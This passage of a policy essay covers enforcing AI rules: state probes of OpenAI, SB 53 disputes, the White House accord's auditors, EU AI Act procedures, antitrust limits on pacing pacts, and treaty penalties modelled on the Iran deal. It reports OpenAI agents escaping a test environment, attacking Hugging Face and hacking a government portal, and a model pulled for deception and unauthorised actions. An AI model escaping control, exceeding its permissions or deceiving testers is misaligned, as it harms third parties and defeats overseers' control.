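These powers mostly don't extend abroad. California can subpoena OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, but it would be unlikely to get training logs from Moonshot in Beijing.

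### California's demand for OpenAI's records

According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI in July 2026, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alabama subpoenaed documents from OpenAI in August under its consumer protection laws, and a coalition of states told the company to stop such tests until it could show that the tests were under control (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own subpoena for documents around the start of October (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

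California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its complaint accuses the company of answering the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It has briefed the attorney general's office several times, published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish a lot without answering an investigator's questions.

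California and OpenAI also disagree about how to interpret the number of incidents. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe. The state replies that in June one of OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Without a rule for counting incidents, a brief escape that harmed nobody adds as much to the total as the theft of medical data.

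The lawsuit may produce better evidence than the subpoenas did. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. That depends on the case not settling first. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, so the records' survival should not have to depend on luck, as it did for South Africa's inspectors.

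### When a company writes its own rule

Some accusations concern a company's own safety promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies promised to be open about how they assess their models' risks. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, but took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

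The facts were mostly public, but there was disagreement over whether an "experimental" model that anyone could use counted as released, and how much Google had to publish about it. The Seoul commitments were voluntary and did not appoint anyone to decide such questions, so the complaint led to publicity but no ruling.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned promises of this kind into legal duties. The biggest AI developers must publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Each company writes its own plan, but it must then follow the plan and not mislead anyone about whether it has.

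The first accusation came in February, after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and the company's plan required extra safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour for models with that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the safeguards were missing. OpenAI answered that they were only necessary if a high-risk model could also work on its own for long periods, and that this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous.

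OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently. In its report on the model, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the cybersecurity risk was high, but it applied the high rating because it could not rule out that level of risk. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but it concluded from substitute tests and expert judgement that the model lacked the ability. If OpenAI had taken the same precaution with autonomy, the safeguards would probably have been required even under its own interpretation.

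Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face attack, experts again asked whether OpenAI had these safeguards in place. The attack makes the question more serious, but it mostly involved a different, internal model, so it cannot show whether the February release broke the law.

In September the Midas Project made a second set of accusations against OpenAI. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI would give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories: cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). The Midas Project could not find these levels for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. OpenAI said it had complied with the law and had assessed these models under its older plan,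 the Preparedness Framework, which remained the basis for handling the most serious risks. But the older plan apparently has no separate assessment for loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face attack had just made prominent.

Neither accusation has led to a public ruling. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The November lawsuit makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, both under broader laws than SB 53. So although California has a regulator with authority over these disputes, OpenAI still largely decides what its plan means.

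Courts often read an ambiguous clause in an insurance contract against the party that wrote it. Regulators could apply the same principle to safety plans. A company that wanted a narrower duty would then have to write it clearly before releasing a model, instead of explaining it in the report published with the model.

### The White House Accord and its missing rules

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, adds an outside auditor. It covers Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* noted that Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and AMD were also at the White House meeting but did not sign.

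The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the accord's text. Each company should have "robust internal controls" that monitor its models during training and use, including for dangerous biological and chemical abilities, and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and fix any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them. Near the end, the companies write that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. This wording is firmer than the "should" used for the four layers, but it is still not enforceable.

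On 3 December the White House announced dates, which CNA reported.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may not know at first what it will check the controls against. The standards are also internal to each company, so two companies could pass audits of quite different strictness.

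Business Standard observed that the accord sets up no common or government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company would presumably choose and pay its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor examines. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what independence means. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter professional requirements, but the gap is real. A company could hire the people who designed its controls to assess them, or exclude the largest risks from the audit and let customers assume that a favourable report covered everything.

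An auditor paid by the company it audits can profit from hiding that company's faults. Suppose an auditor expects to earn a profit of $1 million a year from a client for five more years, and to lose the client if it reports a serious fault. Hiding the fault would cost it $20 million in lost business and damages if anyone found out. If it considers only money, it gains by staying silent whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is below 25%. A regulator could change this incentive by choosing the auditor, rotating firms every year, or publishing enough of each report for outsiders to notice what is missing.

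None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The findings go to the board committee, whose members have a legal duty to the company. Publishing them in full would be unwise because it could show attackers where the controls are weak. But a company could publish the scope of the audit, the auditor's other business with it, and the number of serious faults still unfixed. Desai recommends disclosing conflicts of interest and clearly stating the limits and main findings of each audit.

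The accord also lacks a procedure for disagreements. In Desai's example, an auditor finds a serious security weakness, and the company disputes the finding or tries to narrow the audit. The auditor should stand by its evidence, and the company would decide whether to test further, fix the weakness or restrict the model. The board committee could overrule the managers, but nobody outside the company could reverse the committee's decision.

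American financial auditing has firmer rules because of past scandals. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor and for resolving the auditor's disagreements with managers. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Companies still pay for their own audits, so the conflict of interest remains. But the committee in the AI accord lacks even the explicit powers over the auditor that Sarbanes-Oxley gives a company's committee.

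Some states are starting to regulate AI audits. Illinois requires safety audits, and new Californian laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed embedding outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, in companies with much the same access as employees. These evaluators might notice problems between formal audits, but working beside a company's staff every day may also make them reluctant to criticise their colleagues. Any of these auditors would resemble a neutral inspectorate only if someone other than the company could appoint them and protect them from dismissal.

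### How a company can contest the EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act lets a company contest the presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk". Article 51 bases that presumption on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies book computing time well in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends.

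The company can include arguments that the model does not carry systemic risk despite its size. It might show that inefficient training left the model far behind its competitors. If the Commission finds these arguments unsubstantiated, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification. The company can ask an EU court to annul the decision, but such cases often take more than a year, and newer models may have overtaken the disputed one by then.

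If a company does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The company can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only if it gives detailed new reasons. The Commission may also demand documents and test the model. Under the Act's timetable, the duties on developers began to apply in August 2025 and the Commission's powers to enforce them a year later.

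This procedure puts the burden of proof on the company, much as the Security Council did with Iraq. The burden is fairer here because the company has the model and can test it, whereas Iraq had to account for weapons it had already destroyed. The company also gets a decision from an identifiable authority, which the accord and the Seoul commitments do not offer.

But the company's arguments under Article 52 concern what the count implies, not whether the count is right. A company that estimates its run at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP has no reason to notify anyone, even though the Commission tolerates a 30% error and the true figure could therefore be above 1.2 × 10²⁵. The Commission would have to discover the model and obtain the records before a dispute could start. States could adopt a similar presumption that the accused can rebut, but rivals would first have to agree on who takes the Commission's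 role, a problem that joint commissions avoid by having no judge.

### Why a mutual slowdown might be illegal

On 12 September 2026, Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging AI companies to slow down while safety research caught up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies, alleging that they had made an illegal deal (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country.

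The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to companies doing so together. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's lawyers warn that a court could see a pacing pact as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

To win, the plaintiffs have to prove that an agreement existed. Companies can behave alike or endorse one another's essays without having made one. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That statement is weak evidence of a secret bargain because it asked the government to support a global effort.

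If there was an agreement, the companies might not be able to defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of a society of engineers that stopped its members from competing on price because it believed low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the AI plaintiffs making nearly the same point, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The companies could reply that they were agreeing on how to test a hazardous product, which courts treat more leniently than a limit on competition, though that argument is stronger for shared tests than for a shared schedule.

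Having AI companies verify one another's compliance makes the antitrust problem worse. Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause, as Lawfare quotes them, include several leading companies in several countries stopping together, each checking that the others have stopped, and a decision on "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". To check one another directly, the companies would need to share the size and timing of their training runs. They could use the same information to coordinate release dates or keep products off the market, and the checks would resemble those a cartel needs to catch members who cheat.

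Lawyers and officials disagree about whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both an exemption and new regulations, because the combination could keep out smaller competitors (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption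 but welcomed clearer guidance.

There is currently little guidance on collaboration between competitors. The government withdrew its general guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Officials often cite a 2014 statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

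| Remedy | What it could help with | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing law | Sharing security flaws and warnings about dangerous behaviour | Leaves a pact on pace to the courts |
| New agency guidance | Showing which safety talks regulators consider lawful | Does not bind private plaintiffs |
| Business review, in which the Justice Department assesses a plan in advance | One clearly defined arrangement, such as a shared auditor | The department states only whether it intends to sue |
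| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and some work on standards | Reduces possible damages but does not grant immunity |
| New exemption from Congress | A collective slowdown, including protection from private lawsuits | Could protect the biggest companies from competition |

Guidance is probably enough for companies that want to warn each other about an escaped agent. It would not be enough for a binding slowdown, because subscribers could sue even if every regulator approved. Companies that wanted a binding slowdown would need a statute, preferably one that expires and requires them to let smaller developers take part on fair terms. Congress could also set the limit itself. Each company would then be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals, and a regulator could check the training records without showing them to competitors.

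A company can also act alone. OpenAI cancelled its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model that autumn after tests showed more deception and more unauthorised actions than in its predecessor. The blogger thezvi suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic respond by holding back its own top models until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another rival caught up. Each company could watch the other's public releases without exchanging secrets, but neither could see what the other was still training in private. If they publicly announced their conditions to each other, a plaintiff might call that an agreement too.

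Lawyers at Crowell & Moring think the accord's regular meetings on standards may also raise antitrust concerns. An outside body could reduce the risk by collecting each company's records and telling the others only whether it had met the standard. That body would need rules about who pays it and who hears appeals. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, so they may soon have to write such rules.

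## Deadlines, interim measures and penalties

The disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile each lasted about six years, but 10,000 H100s could finish a training run at the MIRI draft's limit in under three days. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s working at full speed would need about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP, the smallest their draft would monitor. At 40% utilisation, the chips would need 18 days.

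A ruling that comes after a training run ends may be of little use. Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only once the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The parties therefore need an interim measure, a temporary rule about what happens to the run while they argue.

### Continue, pause or seal

The accused developer could continue training, pause, or pause under seal. To pause under seal, it would save and encrypt a checkpoint, then place it with the logs in a store that neither side could open alone.

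| Rule during the dispute | If the accusation is false | If the accusation is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | The accused loses little | The run may finish before anyone rules on it |
| Pause | The accused loses time and pays for idle chips | Training stops, but the developer could copy the half-trained model or delete logs |
| Pause under seal | The accused loses the same time and cannot use its checkpoints | Training stops and the evidence survives, though earlier copies may exist |

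A pause does not destroy any work, because the developer can resume from the checkpoint. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, ten idle days would cost just under $1 million for 2,048 chips and $48 million for 100,000 chips. The developer could reduce this cost by using the chips to run finished models, but it would still lose ten days relative to its competitors.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how likely the accusation is to be true. Suppose that letting a forbidden run finish would do 20 times as much harm as pausing an honest one. A pause then does less harm on average if the chance of a violation is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Even the sceptical government in the earlier example, which put the chance of a violation at only 15% after an alarm, should favour a pause.

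A pause hurts the accused and benefits the accuser, so a state could file a weak complaint against every large run its rival started. Negotiators could discourage this by allowing one pause per run unless new evidence appeared, ending each pause after a fixed number of days, and making the accuser pay for the idle chips if its complaint turned out to be wrong. None of these measures would compensate a developer that fell behind a competitor because of the pause.

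A pause also requires both sides to agree that there is a training run to stop. If one government alleges a secret data centre and the other denies it exists, only an inspection can help.

### The timetable in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whose full text is attached to UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015), set deadlines for handling disputes. Any participant could complain that another was breaking its commitments, and the complaint would then go through a series of steps.

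| Step | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| A Joint Commission of the participants tries to resolve the complaint | 15 days, or longer by consensus |
| Foreign ministers try to resolve it, a three-member advisory board gives a non-binding opinion, or both | 15 days, which the ministers can extend by consensus |
| The commission considers the board's opinion | Up to 5 days |
| If the complaining state is still dissatisfied, it can notify the Security Council, which must vote | 30 days |

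Without extensions, the process would take 65 days. No step ended with a binding decision on whether the accused had broken the deal. The complaining state decided for itself whether the problem was unresolved and amounted to "significant non-performance". It could then stop keeping some or all of its own commitments, and could also go to the council.

A separate procedure covered access to sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA first had to explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification, a step that had no deadline. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the IAEA could request access in writing, and Iran could propose another way to settle the matter. If the two had not agreed within 14 days of the request, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by the votes of five of its eight members. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of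 24 days from the written request.

Iran had a vote on the commission but could not block a decision. The other members were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the EU, Russia and China, so the Western members could reach the five votes needed without Russia or China. The United States left the deal and has not sat on the commission since May 2018, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The four remaining Western members would then have needed a vote from Russia, China or Iran, so the commission could deadlock, which the voting rule was designed to prevent.

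An AI agreement could copy the structure of this procedure but not its 24-day length, because in that time 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could complete eight runs at the MIRI limit. Diplomats can move faster. The commission's rules, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), required a meeting within three days for access disputes and other urgent matters, instead of the usual week.

The deadlines for complaints also proved easy to extend. Britain, France and Germany began the dispute process against Iran on 14 January 2020. The participants extended the discussions on 23 January, and then indefinitely on 4 February, according to Iran Watch. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The dispute resolution mechanism that could lead to the snap back* (2020) pointed out that the deal allowed this, since it set no limit on the number or length of extensions. The extensions gave diplomacy more time,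 but the 15-day limit no longer forced anyone to decide.

### How snapback worked in 2025

The last step of the complaints procedure was known as snapback. The Security Council normally has to adopt a resolution to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto it. Under Resolution 2231, the council instead had to vote on whether to continue the relief from sanctions. If no member proposed a draft resolution to continue it within ten days, the council's president had to propose one. If the council did not adopt such a resolution within 30 days, six earlier sanctions resolutions would apply again.

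Russia and China could therefore no longer protect Iran with a veto, while the United States, Britain or France could use one to bring the sanctions back. Under the resolution, however, the sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that had been lawful when signed, and the complaining state could stop the process by telling the council that the problem was resolved.

Britain, France and Germany notified the council in August 2025. They had little time left, because Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October and a notification needed 30 days to take effect. They offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

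On 19 September the council voted nine to four against continuing the sanctions relief, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension to allow more talks. Russia argued that Iran had already made serious progress by signing an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. France replied that Iran had refused to take concrete steps, such as revealing the location of about 450 kg of enriched uranium. The extension failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, and the 30 days ran out on the evening of 27 September.

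The default determined the result, because if the same nine countries had needed to adopt a resolution imposing sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed it.

Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions ever returned. Russia argued that the three European countries had broken the deal so often that they had lost the right to use snapback. China blamed the American withdrawal in 2018 for Iran's breaches. Iran called the snapback "null and void". Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant that believed there was significant non-performance.

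The wording of the resolution favours Britain. It refers to what the complaining state "believes", and it does not bar a state that has itself broken the deal from complaining. The deal leaves room for a narrower objection, because it required a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process. Critics could argue that the process was never exhausted, because discussions were extended indefinitely in 2020. The Europeans could answer that more than five years was long enough. Neither text assigned anyone to decide whether a notification was valid.

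Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, told the Security Council in December 2025 that the sanctions on Iran had applied again since 27 September and that the UN had restored the sanctions list, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*. But enforcement still depended on ordinary council decisions. In March 2026 the members had to vote on whether to hold a meeting about the sanctions, as the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports.

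By September 2026 the sanctions committee still had no chair and could not work, and Russia and China had rejected all eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that on 17 September they vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members supported it. The French ambassador said France would study how to ensure the sanctions were enforced. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* describes one possibility, a separate monitoring team that included France, Germany, Britain and the United States, similar to the arrangement that followed the UN's North Korea panel.

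Snapback formally restored the sanctions but not a working system to monitor them. It also did not get inspectors back to Iran's uranium, though the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025 had made that much harder. An AI agreement that makes a penalty automatic therefore also needs to make the penalty's monitoring and staffing automatic.

### Complaints and force in the MIRI draft

The complaints procedure in Article XI of the MIRI draft is much faster at first. A state sends its concern to the accused state, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council. The accused state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification, and think even five may be too long.

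Suppose a state complains halfway through a two-week run. If the five days for an answer start with the complaint, the answer is due at the end of day 12. If they start with the acknowledgement, which the wording also permits, it is due halfway through day 13. The council could then order an inspection, and the accused would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Even if the council acted at once, the inspectors might not arrive until the end of day 13 or, under the second reading, halfway through day 14, half a day before the run ends. The accuser could save time by requesting an inspection at the outset.

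The draft sets no more deadlines after the clarification, including for the council's ruling. The council can ask the technical body for documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". Under Article XII, these include sabotaging AI development with cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

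Article XI has no interim measures, but other articles do. The technical body can pause a declared run that shows "worrisome" abilities or behaviour, and a state must halt any run over the limit that it discovers on its territory. The version on If Anyone Builds It also requires owners to switch off chips if the agency cannot be sure that nobody is using them for forbidden work. Inspectors or instruments would then check that the chips stayed off, which is close to a pause under seal, but for chips instead of weights.

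The two versions of the draft have opposite defaults for new training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. In the web version, a run can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period without limit. In the version by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing before it starts, so either country could block the other's training by withholding approval.

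Neither version bars an accused member from voting. On the web version's 15-member council, its vote would matter only if the result was close. On the later version's two-member council, the United States and China could each block a finding of violation against itself. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including an order to pause its own run. Making the accused member abstain would not help, because the accuser would then decide alone. The council would need at least one more member or a default rule for when the two disagreed.

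Article XII lets a state take Protective Actions without a prior council finding if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or "imminently intends" to. It does not specify who judges the evidence, so the state that wants to act would decide for itself. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and states should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first. But the draft makes an exception for "time-sensitive situations", and a training run that takes days would nearly always qualify.

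The web version also contains a presumption that could turn a counting dispute into grounds for force. If a run exceeds the limits and the agency has not "explicitly authorized" it, the treaty presumes that the run is meant to create superintelligence. The run in the earlier example came to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by one rule and 1.12 × 10²⁴ if repeated calculations counted. If the agency had approved that run only by staying silent for 30 days, a rival using the higher count could argue that silence was not explicit authorisation, and that the developer was therefore legally presumed to be building superintelligence.

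The council reviews each Protective Action afterwards and can punish a state that acted wrongly. Under the later version, the United States could block a finding against itself if it had bombed a Chinese data centre. The draft does not provide for compensation. It forbids reprisals against "measured" actions, but China would have to decide, before the council had reviewed the bombing, whether it was measured.

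Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty permits. They think that openly stating the threat makes it a better deterrent, and that written conditions may prevent some abuse. The attacking state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. They also hope the procedure is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling, but this is less convincing because the council has no deadline.

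### What follows detection

In his 1961 essay *After Detection – What?*, Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it also expects a response that would outweigh its gains from the violation. A government that cheats may therefore try to escape the penalty as well as detection, and a democracy may find it hard to respond if the evidence is ambiguous or its voters do not want another confrontation.

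In the inspection game from earlier, inspectors have to check more declarations when governments punish violations less reliably. A state gained 3 points from successful cheating and lost 7 if caught, and inspectors who recognised 90% of violations had to check one declaration in three to deter it. If other governments punished only half of the violations that inspectors found, and a state that escaped punishment kept its gain, inspectors would have to check two declarations in three. If governments punished fewer than a third, even checking every declaration would not deter cheating.

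Daley proposes that states agree in advance on which breaches are significant and what graduated consequences should follow, such as stricter inspection or the suspension of access to each other's markets. Daley does not specify which consequence each breach would bring. One possibility is that a state that failed to deliver a hash on time would have to admit extra inspectors the next day, while a state that refused to admit them would lose its chip imports.

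Snapback at the UN had no such steps. The council could not restore just one of the six resolutions to punish a small breach, and Iran had warned that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal. A complaining state would hesitate to use a penalty that could end the whole agreement, which may help explain why the Europeans waited to use it until the deal was about to expire.

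### Automatic or discretionary penalties

Automatic penalties are more credible because nobody has to muster the political will or the votes to impose them. But they can also punish honest states. In the earlier example of 1,000 declarations, an automatic penalty after one alarm would hit 45 dishonest states and about 48 honest ones. Requiring two independent alarms would reduce this to about 40 dishonest states and two or three honest ones.

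Discretionary penalties let governments consider the evidence and the circumstances, but they also let a powerful state bargain its way out of punishment by offering a trade concession or threatening to leave the agreement. Bargaining is sometimes useful. The Europeans' offer in 2025 could have returned inspectors to Iran, which the sanctions did not do. But a state that expects to negotiate after being caught has less reason to comply.

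Under snapback, a state chose whether to start the process, and sanctions then returned unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, but the states that could trigger it still hesitated for years.

An AI agreement could make early, reversible measures automatic and leave irreversible ones to a vote. One alarm might trigger an inspection and a ten-day pause under seal, and a majority vote that excludes the accused party could extend the pause. Taking away chips or cutting off trade would require a second, independent test and a finding of a violation. The MIRI draft partly does the opposite. Article XI requires the council to find a violation before it can order more monitoring as a penalty, but Article XII lets a state bomb a data centre before any finding.

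The agreement would also have to specify how a penalty ends. Once the UN sanctions on Iran had returned, lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto, so Iran could not be sure that complying would bring relief. A state under an AI penalty would have more reason to cooperate if its chip imports resumed automatically once inspectors confirmed that it had taken agreed steps, such as surrendering the checkpoints and opening the logs.
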